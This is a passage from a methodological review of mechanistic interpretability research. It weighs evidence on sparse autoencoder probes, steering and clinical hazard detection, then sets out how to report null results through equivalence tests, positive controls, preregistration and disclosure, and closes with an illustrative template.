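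The results also depended heavily on the strength of the competing method. An earlier Anthropic study of a single dataset had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined features from the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined features this way, but still limited ordinary probes to the last token, SAE probes went from winning on 2.2% of datasets to winning on 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt. (The paper mentions 60 datasets, but these shares would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46, so the changes rest on a handful of datasets.) Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that another study with positive results for SAE classifiers also compared them with last-token probes, but add that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies differ in other ways.

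Kantamneni and colleagues give good evidence that probes using these SAEs don't consistently do better across many classification tasks. SAE probes may still be better on particular datasets, but that helps only if a researcher can tell in advance which ones. The result doesn't show that the features are wrong, because, as they acknowledge, even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

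### Missed clinical hazards

Detecting something is often easier than correcting it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed cases in four ways. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which is built to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts that a user can change. The other three used Qwen. They call one of these activation patching, but it is a form of steering, because it adds the average difference between flagged and missed cases to the activations. Their "truthfulness" direction comes from the same kind of difference, one layer later. The table gives the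 main results.

| Intervention | Missed cases corrected | Correct cases disrupted | Random control (corrected; disrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85; 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79; 0 of 65 |
| "Patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | Not reported |
| "Patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
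| "Truthfulness" direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79; 7 of 65 |
| "Truthfulness" direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

At strength 1, patching corrected 7.6% of the missed cases (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 15.6%) and disrupted 9.2% of the correct ones (4.3% to 18.7%). A correction rate above about 16% is therefore unlikely at this strength. At strength 5, the same direction corrected 20% of the missed cases, so the poor result at strength 1 is weak evidence of how many the direction can correct.

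The SAE result is the least informative, although it looks the most decisive. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edits, but the edits may have been too small, since editing random features had no effect either. The researchers set the features to their average level in correctly flagged cases, or to twice that level, and tried nothing stronger. The SAE was also unusual. It was trained on only about 63,000 activations, all from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token, which is a lot for a sparse autoencoder. Unless some setting of this SAE can be shown to change an answer, we can't tell from the lack of effect whether hazard features control the model's advice.

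The positive results at high strength also warrant caution. At strength 5, the truthfulness direction corrected ten more cases than it disrupted, while a random direction disrupted six more than it corrected, so the size of the push alone probably doesn't explain the effect. But the researchers computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on. They also don't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases, which matters because steering that made the model recommend urgent care for everybody would correct every missed hazard without disrupting any that the model had already caught.

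The contrast with near-perfect decoding is also less stark than it seems. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but detection rate and AUC are different measures. The probe's accuracy, 96.25% (15 errors in 400 cases), allows a fairer comparison. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe found 129 of the 144 hazards.

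The count of 65 flagged hazards depends on a keyword list that included "call your doctor" but missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list, the count rises to 105, so at least 40 of the 79 "missed" cases weren't missed by this standard. Basu and colleagues say this doesn't bias their estimates of the interventions, because they scored the answers with the same list before and after steering. But they also used the list to sort the cases from which they computed the steering directions, so those directions may partly capture a difference in phrasing.

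A high AUC also doesn't show that the model had recognised the danger. The probe already scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, using an average over all the tokens in the case, so much of the information may have come from individual words.

The source of the cases could also have helped the probe. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Telling the two sources apart would by itself give an AUC of about 0.83. But the difference in source can't explain the whole result. An AUC of 0.982 means the probe misordered roughly 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazardous and a harmless case. Even if every misordered pair consisted of two doctor-written cases, the AUC among doctor-written cases would be about 0.93. If every misordered pair consisted of two real messages, the AUC among real messages, which included only 12 hazards,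 could be as low as about 0.71.

The study therefore shows that these interventions, at these settings, didn't reliably correct the model's advice. It isn't evidence of a general limit on steering. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe more modestly, to flag cases for a person to review. That wouldn't require changing the model, but it would require testing the probe on many more real hazards.

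### Choosing features that steer

Basu and colleagues picked their 20 SAE features because they were associated with hazards. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that steering often works poorly because researchers choose features by what activates them. For example, a feature that is active on "lamps" may detect plural nouns without making the model more likely to output "are".

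The output score is a quick check of whether a feature drives a model's output. The researcher amplifies the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measures whether the words that the feature should promote become more likely. Few features scored highly on both this check and a similar measure of what activates them. Features that reflect the input were mostly in early layers, and those that drive the output were mostly in later ones.

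Arad and colleagues tested the idea on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAEs had steered poorly. It scores text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept, then combines the three scores. The table shows results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
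|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The SAE scores roughly tripled, but only part of the increase came from better selection. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement appeared when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without selection. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge model may be responsible. The score with selection also covers only concepts whose features passed the check, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the same concepts.

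Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each one, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. On several websites, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but still scored below prompting.

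These concepts were also easier, as prompting scored higher with the new labels too. The LoRA figure came from AxBench's own concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that steering had almost caught up with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, which simpler labels alone wouldn't explain. They also found that the output score helped only modestly, so the two replies give different explanations for why the original features did badly.

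Other studies support the point about selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the spacing of directions in an SAE's dictionary partly predicts how strongly a researcher must steer with a feature to get a given effect.

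AxBench's negative result therefore holds for the features and strengths it tested, and choosing better ones can narrow the gap. None of these results shows that SAEs are the best way to control a model. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful for testing whether a feature's label is right.

### Discovering what nobody had thought to look for

In every comparison so far, the researcher had a known target, such as harmful intent or baseball. Some researchers think this misses the point of SAEs, which is to suggest concepts nobody has labelled yet. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe. They find the case for an SAE stronger when a reusable vocabulary of features helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions.

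The question-mark feature at DeepMind is a good example, and the team isn't sure it would have noticed the problem otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that seemed to separate the two was mostly responding to punctuation, and the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

A sparse autoencoder feature for ungrammatical sentences disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote much more often than an ordinary probe did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse than the probe on the rest.

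Here too, a stronger baseline reduced the SAE's advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same problems using logistic regression, for instance by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE considerably easier to use, and they doubt that the probe would work when the misleading pattern is only the second or third strongest.

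These are a few successes that researchers happened to notice, so we can't use them to estimate how often an SAE reveals something useful. They are also discoveries about datasets more than about models. In AuditBench, where the task was to find behaviours planted in models, tools that read the models' internals rarely helped.

The discovery view needs its own test. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time. A researcher could hide ten misleading patterns of different strengths in a dataset, give some analysts an SAE and others only ordinary probes, and count how many patterns each group finds in an hour. If the SAE group found more of the weaker patterns, it would have an advantage that the tests with known targets could not have detected.

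## How to report a weak or negative result

Suppose researchers run the contest with hidden patterns and put four analysts in each group. The analysts who have an SAE find no more patterns than the analysts with ordinary probes. With so few analysts, the researchers could have missed a large advantage, so they couldn't conclude much about whether SAEs help people discover things.

Papers often use one phrase, such as "we found no effect", for four different outcomes. The result may contradict the claim. The test may have been able to detect an effect of a stated size and found none, which is a negative result in the strict sense. The test may have been too weak or noisy to tell, in which case the result is inconclusive. Or the effect may be real but too small, or limited to too few cases, to support the claim.

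### One measurement, several conclusions

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain attention head carries the subject's number to the verb. She ablates it on 400 sentences and checks whether the model still prefers the right verb. Ablation turns 34 right verbs wrong and 30 wrong verbs right, so accuracy falls by 4 in 400, or 1 percentage point. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is

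√(34 + 30 − 4²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.02,

or 2 points. The 90% confidence interval for the fall runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points, where a negative fall is a rise. (All these numbers are made up.) The table gives a model sentence for each outcome.

| Outcome | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| The result contradicts the claim | "If the model needed this head, ablating it should have cost at least 20 points. It cost 1 point (90% interval −2.3 to 4.3), which contradicts that prediction." |
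| Negative result | "Ablating this head changed accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction (a fall of 1 point, 90% interval −2.3 to 4.3)." |
| Inconclusive result | "We can't tell whether ablating this head costs 3 points or more (a fall of 1 point, 90% interval −2.3 to 4.3)." |
| Real effect, but too small or narrow | "Ablating this head cost 4 points (95% interval 2 to 6), and only in sentences with a distracting noun, so it plays a minor part in agreement." |

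The first three sentences differ because they compare the same measurement with effects of 20, 5 and 3 points. Readers can't tell which outcome a paper has found unless the authors state the effect size they used for comparison.

The result also concerns only average accuracy. Ablation changed the verb in 64 of the 400 sentences, and those changes nearly cancelled out. To claim that the head doesn't affect individual sentences, a researcher would have to compare the 64 with the number that change when she ablates other heads.

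### What makes a null result informative

A narrow confidence interval isn't enough to support a negative result, because the intervention may not have worked as intended. For example, Basu and colleagues' SAE edits corrected none of 79 clinical cases, which puts their correction rate below about 4% at 95% confidence, but the edits may have been too small.

Researchers can address this with a *positive control*, a case where the effect is known to exist, to show that their method can detect it. The control should be about as difficult as the real case. Replacing the whole activation from which the model predicts the verb will almost always change the verb, so success there shows little more than that the code runs. A better control is a copy of the model trained to depend on the head by about the amount in question. Makou and colleagues' small transformers with two known mechanisms served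 the same purpose.

Positive controls can also show how much a negative result should change our minds. Suppose researchers plant the effect in ten models and leave ten others unaltered. If they detect it in nine of the models with the planted effect and one of the unaltered models, a negative result on a new model has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which would lower a belief of 50% to 10%. If they detect it in only three of the models with the planted effect and still in one unaltered model, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, and the belief falls only to 44%.

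Before running the test, the researcher can also calculate the smallest effect it would probably detect. An ordinary test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. If the standard error is 2 points, that is 5.6 points, and the test would miss a real effect of 3 points about two times in three. The smallest detectable effect is most useful for planning, because after the data are collected, the confidence interval better shows what they rule out.

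A null result also depends on how hard the researchers tried to make the method work. If they tune a probe over 40 settings but run an SAE with its defaults, the SAE may fail only because of those defaults.

Neglecting the baseline has the opposite effect and makes the new method look better than it is. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied papers that use machine learning to solve equations from physics faster than standard methods do. For a fair comparison, they require that the two methods have equal accuracy or equal running time, and that the standard method be an efficient one for that problem. When they repeated ten published comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. In one of the other three, a claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. A similar rule for steering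 would be to compare methods at equal damage to the text, and to include a well-written prompt as one of the methods.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

"Not significant" is a poor summary of a null result. In the example, an ordinary test of whether the head has any effect gives p = 0.62. A fall of 10 points with a standard error of 20 gives the same p-value, but its 90% interval runs from −23 to 43 points, so the head could be essential or almost irrelevant.

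In an *equivalence test*, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and tests whether the true effect is smaller than that in both directions. With a margin of 5 points, she runs two tests on the fall of 1 point:

- Could the true fall be 5 points or more? The estimate is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 standard errors below that, so p is about 0.02.
- Could accuracy really have risen by 5 points or more? The estimate is (1 + 5)/2 = 3 standard errors away from that, so p is about 0.001.

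Both p-values are below 0.05, so she can treat the effect as equivalent to zero within 5 points. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check that the 90% interval,

1 ± 1.645 × 2 = −2.3 to 4.3,

lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error, and a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end.

With a margin of 3 points, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes zero but its upper end, 4.3, is beyond the margin. No result from this experiment could have passed, because the interval is 6.6 points wide and the range from −3 to 3 is only 6. The researcher could have noticed this from a rough estimate of the standard error before she began. If the fall stayed at 1 point, she would need about 2.7 times as many sentences, or nearly 1,100, to bring the interval within the margin.

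The margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. For instance, if ablating a randomly chosen head often lowers the score by 4 or 5 points, a smaller drop wouldn't show that the head being studied is special.

### Disclosing what the pipeline left out

In a pipeline, authors can hide a negative result by leaving out the method that produced it. Suppose three independent methods have the rates used earlier (80% positive results when the claim is true and 20% when it is false), and one gives a positive result while the other two give negative ones. If the claim had a 20% chance of being true beforehand, a reader who sees only the positive result would raise that to 50%, but a reader who sees all three should lower it to about 6%.

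Authors should list every method they tried on the question, including any they dropped, and say why they dropped it. Some reasons have nothing to do with the answer. For example, if an SAE reconstructs the activations too poorly to meet a limit set in advance, the authors can leave it out of the argument and say so. But if they dropped the SAE because it had no clear feature for plural subjects, that is a result, and readers may want to know whether the SAE or the model is responsible.

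Authors should report conflicting results next to the main finding, along with the explanations they haven't ruled out. They should also say whether the conclusion holds without its weakest evidence. A suitable disclosure for the lamps example might be: "We also trained a verbaliser, which named the subject's number correctly in 90% of cases. A model given only the text did as well, so we don't count this result as evidence. Steering with the SAE feature changed the verb only at strengths that also made the text incoherent. We therefore base our conclusion only on the patching result."

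### Deciding before looking

A pre-registered plan, like the one Mahale published for his circuit analyses, should state the hypothesis, the test and the rule for interpreting the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists pre-registration, larger samples and corrections for multiple tests among the reforms that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate. For a null result, the margin is the most important thing to fix in advance. A researcher who has already seen the interval from −2.3 to 4.3 can choose a margin of 5 points to report a negative result, or 3 points to avoid rejecting a hypothesis they favour.

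Exploratory work is hard to pre-register because someone browsing an SAE's dictionary for surprising features can't plan tests of features nobody has seen. She can explore one set of texts, register a test of whatever she finds, and run it on another set. The paper should say which findings came from exploration and which from the registered test. If she has to depart from the plan, she can report the change, her reason and, where possible, what the original analysis would have shown.

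Preregistration is also harder to trust in interpretability than in psychology. A researcher with a public model can run the experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards without anyone being able to tell, whereas a psychologist can't know how people will answer before recruiting them. To prevent this, a colleague could hold back the test sentences until the plan is public, or the plan could cover a model that its developer hasn't yet released. Even with these safeguards, preregistration doesn't fix a poorly designed test.

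In a *registered report*, reviewers judge the question and the method before the results exist, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the outcome. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that such early feedback would be especially useful in machine learning because computing costs are rising. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) also proposes publication regardless of the result, but accepts that this won't suit all machine learning research, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

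### How many negative results go missing

If twenty groups test a false claim at the 5% level, about one will get a positive result by chance. If only that group publishes, the only paper on the claim will support it. This is *publication bias*, and there is some evidence of it in machine learning.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine learning method with that of a standard method for solving equations related to fluids. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that the machine learning method was faster or otherwise better, and 4 claimed that it was worse. Sixty of the 76 used a weak baseline. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of those, 220 mentioned only positive results, and none mentioned only negative results.

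McGreivy and Hakim then compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles about another technique. They argue that people who use this technique know it is slower than standard methods. The abstract mentioned speed or the amount of computation in 80% of the winning articles and 8% of the others. McGreivy and Hakim call all this evidence of biased reporting rather than proof. Some authors in the second group may have cared about something other than speed. The review also excluded the slower technique, which probably raised the 93% slightly, although few papers on that technique report speed.

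*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Anne Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, since researchers may prefer registered reports for claims they already doubt.

None of these figures comes from interpretability research. Interpretability researchers mostly publish at the same conferences as other machine learning researchers, so we expect a similar bias, but its size is unknown.

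### Where negative results can appear

The main machine learning conferences have begun to make room for negative results. NeurIPS (2026) now asks authors to choose a contribution type, and one option is "Negative Results". One of its examples of this type is a 2016 paper showing that the usual explanations of why models work on new data couldn't account for deep learning.

According to its reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS won't accept a paper that only reports that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. The paper must also analyse the failure in more depth, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict a widely held view. It doesn't have to offer a solution. A careful finding that one SAE feature doesn't control the verb would probably fail the last two requirements. These criteria are sensible for choosing papers that many people will want to read, but they still make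 acceptance depend on results, so they can't remove publication bias.

Researchers who repeat earlier studies can also present their results through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and will be an official track of the NeurIPS 2026 conference (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*). The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper first, and the papers are not part of the conference proceedings. NeurIPS called the arrangement an experiment in its May 2026 newsletter.

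Smaller venues have existed for longer. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) mentions a NeurIPS workshop for unexpected negative results, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", and an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning, which has seen little activity in recent years. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) notes that digital publishing has mostly removed lack of space as a reason to leave such results out. The journal's low activity suggests that providing space isn't enough to get them published.

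Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, think critiques of published work lack prestige. They describe a researcher who found that a new training method had outperformed only a badly tuned baseline. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it because he thought the field wouldn't value one. Their proposed track would publish peer-reviewed critiques and link each one to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would assess whether the critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim, helps correct the record and concerns influential work. The track would also accept papers arguing that a result is reproducible but that its authors misinterpreted it.

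One objection is that such a track would attract petty or hostile papers. Another is that refutations can be wrong too. In one example, critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues, who give this example, reply that the criticised authors should take part in the review. They also acknowledge that some of their case rests on anecdotes, because little peer-reviewed evidence exists about what happens to critiques.

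Laboratories can publish small results as short notes, which can save other researchers weeks of work. Well before its 2025 update on SAEs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a set of notes that didn't meet its own bar for a paper. In one, the team replicated an Anthropic technique for reducing the number of SAE features that never activate. It worked less well than the older technique until the team modified it. In another, the team tried to train SAEs on compressed versions of transformers compiled from known programs, and had so much difficulty that it came to doubt the compression was possible. Nobody outside the team had reviewed the notes, and the team expected some to be wrong, so it tried to state how confident it was in each.

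### A platform for continuous reviewing

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want to collect *meta-results* in one place. These include critiques, negative results, replications, small extensions and unfinished experiments. Many already exist but are scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where someone who reads only the original paper won't see them. For example, they cite a forum comment describing a test of the indirect object circuit with a different method, which recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original faithfulness score suggested.

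Their proposed platform would complement peer review and have no deadline. For the null result on the attention head, it might work like this:

1. The researcher uploads the result, the code and the sentences to a repository linked to the claim about the head.
2. Other people comment on a single plot or choice of metric, repeat the test with another kind of ablation, or continue the experiment. The platform records who contributed what.
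3. A page for the claim gathers results from several papers and shows which assumptions and experiments the claim depends on. If somebody refutes one of those assumptions, the people following the claim get a warning.
4. If the same lesson keeps coming up, such as "test for backup heads", a user proposes it as a guideline. Others argue for or against it with links to experiments, and professional auditors can consult the discussion.

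Readers could filter the comments, for example to see only those from verified experts. Language models would help trace long chains of claims and suggest how certain each claim is, but people would make the final judgement.

The hardest part would be getting people to use the platform. Checking another researcher's plot earns little credit, and researchers writing a new paper have deadlines to meet. Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that list a person's reviews, replications and negative results, much as GitHub profiles show programmers' code. This would help only if employers and universities came to value such a record. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues plan to test interest through surveys and workshops. But the forum comments they cite show that some researchers will do this work without formal credit.

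### Objections to reporting standards

A checklist can make a weak study look rigorous. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a study about a model that flags signs of a heart attack. The auditors find that the data and baselines are sound, and they reproduce the main patching results, so the study would pass a checklist that stopped at reproducibility. But the auditors then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare "urgent" with "not urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

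Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be one consideration among many, never proof that a study is correct. It also helps to request numbers on the form. An answer to "How large was the planted effect, and how often did you find it?" gives readers more to check than a yes to "Did you use a positive control?"

Others object that interpretability is too young for standards, or changes too fast for them to stay useful. Lan and colleagues answer that an open process of drafting and revision can start early without fixing the rules, and that general approaches such as patching and steering will probably outlast any single technique. This answer is convincing for basic practices, since an interval or a list of dropped methods will be just as useful when today's SAEs are obsolete. It is less convincing for fixed thresholds, such as a minimum faithfulness score, because nobody yet knows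 the right value. The time required is also a fair concern, since planting an effect in ten models could take longer than the original study.

Standards can also discourage exploration if reviewers reject an interesting observation because it came without a hypothesis or a margin. Lan and colleagues want to keep the requirements minimal, and want auditors to mark a study that couldn't meet a requirement as more uncertain instead of rejecting it. The requirements should also depend on what the paper claims. "We noticed a feature that is active on plural subjects" needs only an accurate account of how the researcher found it, but a claim that the feature does or doesn't control the verb needs a test.

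### A one-page template

The right-hand column is filled in for the ablated head, again with made-up details.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and prediction | The model needs this head to choose the verb, so ablating it should cost at least 5 points of accuracy |
| Planned or exploratory | We found the head by exploring 300 sentences, then registered this test before running it on new ones |
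| Model, data and intervention | Pythia-1B, 400 sentences with one distracting noun, head output replaced by its average |
| Smallest effect that matters | 5 points, because ablating a random head often costs 4 or 5 |
| Detectable effect | 5.6 points, detected 80% of the time |
| Positive control | In ten copies of the model trained to lose about 6 points without this head, we detected the loss in eight |
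| Tuning | No settings to tune for the ablation; the same sentences and averages for 20 random heads |
| Result | Accuracy fell by 1 point (standard error 2, 90% interval −2.3 to 4.3), and 64 of 400 verbs changed |
| Outcome | Negative result for effects of 5 points or more, inconclusive for effects of 3 |
| Everything tried | Probe, patching, ablation and a verbaliser; we gave the verbaliser no weight because a text-only model did as well |
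| Results that disagree | Patching this head between singular and plural sentences covered 30% of the difference in score |
| Without the weakest part | The conclusion is the same without the probe |
| What remains possible | A backup head takes over after ablation, or the head matters in other kinds of sentence |
| Where to find the rest | Code, sentences, the registered plan and the results of every run, including failed ones |
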